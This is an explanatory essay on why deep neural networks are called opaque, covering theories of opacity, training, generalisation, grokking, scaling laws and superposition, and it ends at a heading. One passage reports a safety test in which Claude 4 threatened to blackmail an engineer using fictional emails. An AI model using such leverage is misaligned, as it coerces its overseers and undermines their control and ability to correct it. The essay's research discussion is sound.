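# The opacity of deep neural networks and the comparison with the human brain

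## What does it mean to call a neural network opaque?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of a great many small calculations, each feeding into others. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers on a large set of examples are good enough, rather than writing out the rule that turns an input into an answer. Such networks recognise faces, translate text and produce the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

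People often call deep neural networks opaque, or black boxes. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it works, even if they can inspect every part. The word is used for largely unrelated complaints. A company may keep its model secret, a judge may be unable to read computer code, or an engineer who can see the whole network may still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Knowing what the parts of a network are, and what it would mean to follow them, helps to distinguish these complaints.

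### The parts of a network

The basic part is the neuron, or unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give its arithmetic in a line or two. With two inputs x1 and x2, a neuron computes

activation = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b)

Here w1 and w2 are weights, numbers that set how strongly each input affects the neuron, and b is a bias, a constant that raises or lowers the total. The function f is very simple. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves the total z alone if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The function has to be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. Otherwise a large network could do no more than a small one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

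After training, a neural network's weights are the same for every input, and they are what a company stores and guards when it keeps a model. The activations exist only while the network is processing an input, and they differ from one input to the next.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. The layers in between are called "hidden", and a network with many of them is called "deep". The vocabulary goes back to a simplified model of the biological neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, though Jurafsky and Martin note that modern work on language no longer draws on that biology.

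### A network small enough to understand

Jurafsky and Martin work through a network with two inputs, each either off (0) or on (1), and two hidden neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

There are only four possible inputs, so anyone can check them all.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
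| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on, a function called "exclusive or". We can also see why. The first hidden neuron counts the inputs that are on. The second stays at zero unless both are on, and in that case the network subtracts 2 from the count, so the output is 0. Otherwise, the output is the count itself.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single perceptron, an early kind of neuron that outputs 1 when its weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise, cannot compute this function. To output 0 when both inputs are off, the perceptron must have b ≤ 0. To output 0 when both are on, it must have w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. But to output 1 when only one input is on, it must have w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, and adding those gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, so the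 network needs a hidden layer.

Someone who understands this mechanism can predict what the network will do in new situations. If an engineer changes the −2 in the last line to −1, the two terms no longer cancel when both inputs are on, and the network computes "at least one is on". The person can also see that "exactly one is on" describes the network only for inputs of 0 and 1. If the network receives an input its designer never had in mind, such as x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, then h1 is 3, h2 is 2 and the output is −1, which means nothing as a yes or no. Understanding in this fairly demanding sense means being able to state the rule, identify the parts that carry it out, and predict what happens after a change or outside the usual range.

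A reader can learn almost nothing from a single weight on its own, because doubling both weights going into h1 and halving the weight on h1 in the last line leaves every answer the same.

### Billions of weights that nobody chose

Jurafsky and Martin say they chose the weights in their example themselves. In real networks, training sets the weights, and there are many more of them.

Current debate centres on language models, which are networks that take in text and output a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In a later draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that takes in "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A long chatbot reply takes hundreds or thousands of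 such runs.

Most large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text and updates the lists in a series of blocks. One of the two main parts of each block, attention, moves information from one token's list into another's (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). Earlier slides (Rose-Hulman, 2024) give the example of the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". What should come next depends on whether "it" means the chicken or the road, so the list for "it" needs information from those earlier words, which attention supplies. The course notes *Interpretability*, following a 2021 analysis by Elhage and colleagues, divide attention into two calculations that researchers can study separately, one that determines how much each earlier token counts and another that determines what information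 it contributes.

The other part of a block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which handles one token at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum and then applies a simple function to it, as h1 and h2 did above. When people talk about a language model's neurons, they usually mean these.

All of this fits into little code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a 200-line Python file that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT. In *microgpt* (2026), he describes the file as containing the full algorithmic content and adds that "Everything else is just efficiency." A programmer can read it in an afternoon. But what a large model has learned is stored in its parameters (its weights and biases), which are not in the file. Karpathy's model has 4,192 parameters, according to Julio's *Demystifying AI* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, and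 Jurafsky and Martin put the largest models at many trillions.

Producing one token with the Llama model takes about one multiplication per parameter. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need almost 13,000 years to produce that token.

Length is only part of the problem. In the small network, a person picked the weights to compute a chosen function, so each neuron had a known job. Nobody picked a language model's weights to give each neuron a job, and a neuron may not have a single job that a person could name. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

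### Secrecy, lack of training and mismatch

In a 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is the observer's lack of training. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once, and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

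All of these forms of opacity apply to language models, but they affect different people. A member of the public who uses a closed model over the internet first encounters secrecy, because they can see only the text that goes in and comes out while the company keeps the weights private. Companies can choose to release the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3.1.

Even after publication, most people lack the training to understand what has been published. *What is transparency*, a chapter of the online course Ethics of AI, makes this point about automated decisions by public authorities. Legislators in some countries have discussed publishing the program code, but most citizens could not understand it. A file of 405 billion numbers would be no easier for them. People can remedy this kind of opacity by studying or by relying on someone who has studied, as they do with medicine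 and tax law.

An engineer who has both the weights and the technical training still cannot say why the model gave one answer rather than another. Only mismatch explains this. A law that forced companies to disclose their models would end the secrecy but would not remove the mismatch, though it would allow more people to work on it.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers now tend to start from a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave while writing about computer simulations in science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. He also defines a stronger notion, essential epistemic opacity, which applies when the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of those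 elements.

On the weaker definition, a process is opaque to a particular person, so calling a model opaque is incomplete without specifying to whom. This kind of opacity can also end. The network for "exactly one is on" is opaque to someone seeing the three formulas for the first time, but it stops being opaque once they spend a few minutes working through them with a pencil. A language model can be more opaque to its users than to its developer, and more opaque to the developer now than after a few more years of research.

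Whether a neural network is essentially opaque depends on which elements of its computation count as relevant. Humphreys leaves this to depend on the kind of process, and observes that one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as essential while another finds it too trivial to mention. If every multiplication in a language model is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to every human being, because no one lives the 13,000 years it would take to work through them. A large payroll system is essentially opaque by the same standard, though few people worry about that. If the relevant elements are the larger steps of the computation, whatever those turn out to be, then whether people can know them is a question for research.

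Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg to explain why following the small steps would not be enough. Weinberg describes a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and prints the results on a huge amount of tape. Nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature by reading through the tape. Physicists, however, have the concept of temperature and know how to calculate it from the motion of the molecules. A record of a language model's activations is like the tape, but researchers are still looking for many of the concepts that would summarise it.

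Some writers doubt that such concepts exist. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball uses Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which means that there is no shorter way to work out what a system will do than to run it. Ball suspects that neural networks are like this and that some of what they contain has no rational explanation. He may be right about some of it. But irreducibility is about predicting a process in full detail, and people can understand a lot without doing that. In Weinberg's glass of water, anyone with a thermometer and some physics can predict how the water will cool, even though no one can predict the path of a given molecule.

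### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel specifies what kinds of knowledge can be missing when a system is opaque, which Humphreys's definition leaves open. Creel considers only the opacity that skilled people face when working on their own systems, not opacity due to secrecy or lack of training. These people may not know the algorithm, how the code implements it, or what happened on a particular run. Creel calls these three kinds of knowledge functional, structural and run transparency, and argues that having one does not guarantee the others.

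The algorithm is the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Creel notes that a machine-learning system has at least two, the learning algorithm and the algorithm that training produces. Developers of language models know the first very well; it is in Karpathy's 200 lines. To explain an answer, they would need to know the second. In the small network, the second was "count the inputs that are on, and cancel if both are". Nobody can yet state the second algorithm for most of what a large language model does.

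Knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm is harder to define for a deep network than for ordinary software. An engineer can map the components of an ordinary program and the task each one performs. Creel argues that such a map is not enough for a deep network, whose working units are tiny, simple and extremely numerous. A person could trace an image through every neuron of a smaller network and correctly predict the classification without knowing how much each neuron contributed or why the classification was right. A language model's Python code is readable, but its weights determine most of the behaviour that lines of code determine in other programs, and they have no comments explaining what they do.

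Creel uses this to criticise a definition by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls a model "simulatable" if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The Llama model clearly isn't simulatable, but Creel's objection would apply even to a model that was. Following one input to its output shows a person only one path through the system, and a system may have a few easy paths, such as one that leads straight to an error message, among many that nobody can follow.

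The run is a single execution of the program, on particular hardware and with particular data. Some errors at this level can't be found by studying the algorithm or the code. Creel's example is the balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays can corrupt stored data by flipping individual bits. For a language model, the run includes the user's prompt, any instructions the company placed before it, and the random draws that picked each token, so the same question can get two different answers even when nothing has gone wrong. The gap between what a developer and a user of a closed model can see is widest at this level. The developer can log all of this and read every activation, while the user sees only the prompt and the reply.

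Creel also counts knowledge of the training data here, and gives an example from image recognition. Google researchers generated pictures to show what a network associated with the label "dumbbell", and the dumbbells in them had arms attached. Presumably the training images included few or no dumbbells without someone lifting them. The researchers could not have learned this from the code. The equivalent check for a language model is daunting. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, for example, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

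### Looking inside and understanding what is there

At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience in a quiz which groups of people fully understand how modern AIs work. The answer on the slide was that AIs are black boxes and no one fully understands them. Henry (2026), an amateur researcher who was there, objects in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that this answer conflates the claim that we cannot look inside AIs with the claim that we do not understand what we see there.

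The first claim is true for outside users of a closed model, but not for its developer or for anyone who has downloaded a model with published weights, since they can read every weight and activation. The second claim is largely true for all of them. Henry grants that nobody fully understands these systems and regards this as normal for a young field. The distinction between the two claims does not settle whether people should be comfortable with this lack of understanding in a technology already in wide use.

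*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) criticises the ideal of transparency, in part because people sometimes assume that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. A 1991 incident, described in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Castelvecchi, 2016), shows the difference even in a network that was tiny by present standards. Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, had trained the network to steer a military Humvee from camera images. As the vehicle approached a bridge, it swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He had built the system and could inspect any number in it, but he found the cause only by testing its responses to different kinds of images. The network had been using the grass at the side of the road to tell which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass.

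Pomerleau's method did not require access to the weights, and an outsider with enough test images might have made the same discovery. Some techniques use only a system's inputs and outputs. Creel describes one called LIME, which varies the input around a single case, records how the answers change and fits a simple formula to the pattern. Applied to a system that diagnoses illness, it might report that sneezing and headache, with no fatigue, led to a diagnosis of flu. A doctor can use that explanation, and it can reveal that the system relied on an absurd correlation. But the formula describes the system's behaviour only for cases similar to that patient's. The system itself combined hundreds or thousands of small factors, not a short list of symptoms, and LIME does not make those factors any clearer.

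## What do developers know about the models they train, and what do they not know?

Training produces the many small factors that a deep network combines. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) says that researchers "design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

### How training sets the weights

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a score of how wrong the network's answers are. The procedure is called gradient descent. A program calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats.

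A network with a single weight can show one training step. Its prediction is w·x, where the weight w is 1 and the input x is 2, and the right answer is 6. The loss is half the squared error, and the engineer has chosen a step size of 0.1.

prediction = w·x = 1 × 2 = 2

loss = ½ × (2 − 6)² = 8

gradient = (prediction − target) × x = (2 − 6) × 2 = −8

new w = 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8

new prediction = 1.8 × 2 = 3.6

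The gradient is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. After this step the loss is 2.88. A second step takes the prediction to 4.56, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the prediction is exactly 6. With a step size of 0.6, each step would overshoot by so much that the error would grow.

In a deep network, a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it, so backpropagation works backwards from the output. For example, a network with two weights in a row might compute h = w1·x and then predict w2·h, with x = 2, w1 = 1, w2 = 3 and a target of 10. Then h is 2, the prediction is 6 and the error is −4. The gradient for w2 is the error times h, or −4 × 2 = −8. To get the gradient for w1, the program multiplies the error by w2, which gives −4 × 3 = −12, and then by x, which gives −24. The gradient for w1 is larger in magnitude because w2 triples the effect of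 a change in w1 on the prediction.

The same calculation, repeated layer by layer, gives the gradient for every weight in a single backward pass. An engineer could instead change each weight slightly, one at a time, and rerun the network to measure the change in the loss. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would take 405 billion runs per training step.

A language model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "So long and thanks for all" and the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, the loss at that token is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. With a probability of 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. The average over all the tokens in a text is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 has a loss of about 11.8, which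 is roughly where training starts.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a text. Nobody has to mark its answers, because the text already contains that token. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure makes whatever earned a good score more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

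In most networks, engineers choose the wiring pattern (how many layers there are and which units feed into which), and training sets only the strengths of the connections, called weights. Training can push a weight to nearly zero, which in effect cuts the connection, but it can't add one that the design leaves out.

### What developers know exactly

Someone has to write the mathematics of a network as code before the network can exist. As Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, points out, that code defines both what the network consists of and how it learns. A developer therefore knows quite a lot:

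- the architecture, down to every multiplication and the order in which they happen
- the objective, meaning the loss and the scores used in reinforcement learning
- the training data, in the sense of having the files
- every weight, and every activation for any input the developer cares to run
- how to rerun a computation, or change one number in it and see what difference that makes

Llama's developers have its training text but don't know everything in it, because it is far longer than anyone could read. Repeating a large computation exactly also takes care, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. Both are practical difficulties, and neither is considered mysterious.

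Neel Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside trained networks.

Developers of older AI programs understood what the numbers in them meant. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book on the danger of human extinction from AI, compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could say what each number represented and predict, with some confidence, what changing it would do. They tuned some of the numbers by analysing master games instead of picking every value by hand, but they had decided in advance what each one stood for, such as the importance of a safe king. An engineer can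 change a weight in a language model and observe the result, but usually can't predict it.

### What they mostly cannot derive

The architecture, the data and the starting weights together determine the result of training, apart from rounding differences. Everything about the finished model therefore follows in principle from things the developer knows, but in practice the developer can learn what the model is like only by training it and then testing it.

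Developers find out what a trained model can do mainly by testing it. They may expect a model trained on more code to program better, but they cannot tell from the training data which kinds of bugs it will handle.

Tests also tend not to show how a model does a task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave an example from finance in *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), an episode of the podcast In Good Company. If someone checks a model's forecasts against past market data that were in its training set, the model may have memorised what happened next. Its answers would look the same if it had deduced them, but memorised answers would be no use for forecasting next year's market.

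The method a network has learned matters most when the input is unfamiliar. The network that steered Dean Pomerleau's Humvee did well until it reached a bridge. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2025) describes a more recent case. During a safety test, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails, and the model threatened to blackmail an engineer over an affair. Anthropic found this behaviour before release but could not fully explain it. Without an explanation, it is hard to judge which other situations would produce similar behaviour.

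### Why trained networks work on new data

Theorists have also had trouble explaining why trained networks generalise, meaning that they do well on examples that were not in their training data. Older statistical theory linked generalisation to a model's capacity, or how wide a range of data it can fit. It implied that a model flexible enough to fit any data would fit the chance details of its training set along with the pattern, and so fail on new examples.

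Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels. They took a standard set of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained the networks as usual. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned all 50,000 random labels. There was no pattern to find, so it can only have memorised them, and on new pictures it did no better than chance. Yet the same network, trained in the same way on the true labels, classified about 86% of new pictures correctly. Capacity alone therefore cannot explain why the network generalised only when trained on the true labels.

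Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that existing theory can account for this. A model may be able to fit anything and still lean towards simple solutions when the data allow one. He shows the same behaviour in a high-order polynomial with a penalty on the higher powers, which fits pure noise perfectly but draws a sensible curve through structured data. The mathematics is an old bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

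error on new data ≤ training error + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained model in a code fixed before training. The number of weights in the model enters the formula only through K.

A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels, each with ten possible values, must contain about 166,000 bits of information. The square root in the bound is then greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. If a network trained on the true labels could be compressed to 10,000 bits (an invented figure), the square root would be about 0.26, and the bound would guarantee an error at most 26 percentage points above the training error.

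This seems to me a good answer to the puzzle as Zhang and colleagues posed it.

But it concerns the average error on new data of the same kind. A developer who knew that a compact description of the model existed would still not know what the description was, or how the model would behave on a different kind of data.

Other theorists aim for a broader theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory is taking shape that describes training through coarse, aggregate quantities, and proposes calling it "learning mechanics". If it succeeds, it would describe training roughly as thermodynamics describes Weinberg's glass of water, but it would not by itself explain why a model gave a particular answer.

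### A network that researchers worked out in full

Sometimes a network memorises first and generalises much later. Power and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97, and showed them only half of each table. In one run, accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps, then rose to near-perfect by about a million. The researchers called this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

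Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and a person can find this by turning the hand nine twelfths of a circle and then another five twelfths. The network had learned to do much the same thing. It represents each number as an angle, through its sine and cosine, and combines the two angles with the identities for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then gives each possible answer c a score that is close to

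sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k takes five values that the network settled on in training. Each k corresponds to a hand that moves at a different speed. At the right answer every cosine equals 1. With only the slowest hand (k = 1), the answers on either side would score 0.998, almost a tie, but hands of different speeds disagree about the wrong answers and agree about the right one.

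The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. The network still answered correctly when they kept only the five frequencies, and it failed when they removed those five. The account meets the same demanding standard of understanding as the one for the "exactly one is on" network, even though nobody designed this network.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the clock method had been forming gradually, well before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The jump came when the training procedure, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers. So an ability that appears suddenly in tests can have developed gradually inside the network. It would be useful to track this development in large models, but Nanda and colleagues could measure it here only because they had already worked out the method the network ended up using.

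Even for modular addition, knowing the task would not have been enough to predict the method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained other networks on the same task and found that some of them used a different procedure. Fairly modest changes to a network's design could change which procedure it learned. If developers cannot tell from the task and the training set how a network will add two numbers, they are unlikely to be able to tell how one will write a legal brief.

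### Predicting the loss and predicting abilities

Developers can forecast one property of a large model, its loss, quite well before they train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss falls as a power law in each of three quantities, the amount of computation, the amount of data and the number of parameters, as long as the other two aren't limiting. For computation the exponent was about 0.05, so using ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). These results came from fitting curves to many training runs, not from a theory of what networks learn.

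OpenAI relied on such a curve for GPT-4. According to its technical report (2023), the company accurately predicted the model's final loss on internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also forecast the success rate on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict, such as performance on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse at this, so a forecaster extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well.

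Part of the trouble may lie in how researchers score abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many apparent leaps come from all-or-nothing tests, which make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time gets 11% of answers right. At 95% per step it gets 60% of answers right, and at 99% it gets 90%.

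The point is sound and helps explain some surprises, but it helps a forecaster only if they know in advance which steps a task needs and how good the next model will be at each. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall by the same amount whether a model gets better at algebra or at guessing the next word of a press release.

### OpenAI's loss record

Companies rarely publish how the loss of their models has changed over time, but OpenAI did so in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposes that developers track this process by its loss and use that measure in shared safety standards.

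The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same set of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose at a rate of about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

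The sevenfold figure is less certain than the decimal suggests. METR's estimates range from fourfold to tenfold depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the scores may not correct for this. The set of test code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

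A real break could also have a fairly ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the recent slope is steep because delayed progress arrived together, and the ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was so flat. Anthropic's loss curve fits this reasonably well. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

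Developers may not be able to predict a model's capabilities from its loss alone. Mowshowitz observes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

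The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Techkoll reports that two broad indices of model capability, one from the research group Epoch and one from METR, show no break to match the one in early 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that gains in this skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but this forecast doesn't specify which abilities the model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

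### What "3%" could mean

People inside the companies are mostly frank about how little they understand their models. Outsiders often quote a figure that Amodei gave in the same 2024 podcast. The host, who heads the firm that manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked whether research on the inside of models would solve the problem of not knowing how they work. Amodei would not say "solve" and answered, "Maybe we now like understand 3% of how they work".

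Amodei went on to explain that researchers could find features inside a model, which are properties it represents internally, such as hedging or a genre of music. Anthropic thought it had found only a small fraction of them, and it did not understand how they interact to produce the behaviour people see. He used a round number to describe this early stage of research and did not present it as a measurement. His later essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) makes the same admission without a figure.

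The other remark that circulates comes from Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes it alongside the 3% figure as "We don't understand how neural networks work", adds that Nanda "strongly seconded" it, and concludes that no one knows how AI works. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the full 2024 sentence, which opens more mildly. Gao thought it "quite accurate to say" this, so he was endorsing a summary of the field. Nanda, who agreed, had by then published a complete account of one small network, so the summary can hardly mean that researchers understand nothing.

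In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false, and the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, conceded that it was "clearly incorrect".

The percentage of a network that someone understands depends on what is measured, and different measures can give very different results. Take the small network from earlier, which computes "exactly one is on". Suppose an engineer has worked out that its first hidden neuron counts the inputs that are on, but knows nothing about the second. The engineer understands half of the hidden neurons and, by treating the count as the answer, would correctly predict three of the four outputs, or 75%. But they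 would be wrong when both inputs are on, the only case that distinguishes "exactly one" from "at least one", so they arguably don't understand what the network does.

In a large model, 3% could mean the share of features that researchers have found, the share of behaviour they can explain, or the share of the computation they could replace with a description and still get the same answers. Amodei's explanation suggests the first, but the total number of features is unknown. That total also grows as models become more complex, so a team could find more features each year and still have found a smaller percentage of them. When the host asked whether understanding was advancing faster than the models were becoming complex, Amodei called this "the thing we're contending with".

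Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be "to tackle the big problems in AI". These figures are lower, but they measure progress toward a goal rather than the share of a model that researchers understand. The two also write that researchers have not reached a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, though they say they did not calculate this figure.

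## Can the individual neurons of a network be read?

Anyone who wants to put a figure on how much of a model people understand has to choose something to count, and the obvious choice is the neuron. In the network for "exactly one is on", each hidden neuron had a job that fits into a short phrase. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, remark how convenient it would be if large networks were like that, with one neuron that fires only for the colour red and another only for a curve facing left. (A neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero.)

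For years most researchers thought that the individual neurons of large networks were very hard to read. In 2026 several groups found that the neurons of modern language models are much easier to read than expected, and researchers now disagree about how much this changes.

### Neurons with several jobs

The best-known unreadable neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers built in 2014. It responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice.

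Neurons in language models looked harder to read. In 2023 a team at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. The paper studied a one-layer transformer, which it called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". A rater scored the model's neurons from 0 to 14 for how well any hypothesis explained them. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not come up with a hypothesis.

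In the same year, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, a model from 2019. A good explanation should let someone predict when the neuron fires and how strongly. Only 5,203 of the explanations, about 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues proposed a reason training would produce such neurons. A network may need to track more features than it has numbers to store them in. It could then give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

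Suppose a network has two numbers in which to store three features, such as "text in French", "text about cooking" and "text in capitals". It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active features by adding up their directions. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored numbers by the matching numbers in that feature's direction and adding the results. When only one feature is active, the result is 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The function max(0, z) then sets the two false readings to 0.

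| Active features | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | After the cutoff at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features active, each reads only 0.5, so which features are present is still clear from the readings, but their strength is understated. With all three active, their directions cancel and the network stores nothing.

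Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when any of them is active, there is about a 1% chance that another is too. If each is active half the time, that chance is 57%. Most things a text can be about come up rarely, which suits superposition. Features can also interfere less in a larger network. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016, compared with 0.5 for the three directions in the plane, so such a space can hold far more than 4,096 directions that barely interfere.

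The two stored numbers would look polysemantic to a researcher who examined them one at a time. The first is 1 for French and −0.5 for cooking or capitals, and the second is positive for cooking and negative for capitals.

But a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, two neurons could store two features along the diagonals, one as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there is a dimension for each feature and the two do not interfere. The cat-and-car neuron was therefore evidence of polysemanticity, and superposition was one theory of its cause.

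If, as the theory holds, a network represents features with the same neuron merely because they rarely occur at the same time, many other combinations would have worked about as well. A researcher who found that cats and cars share a neuron would then learn almost nothing about how the network treats either.

### Sparse autoencoders

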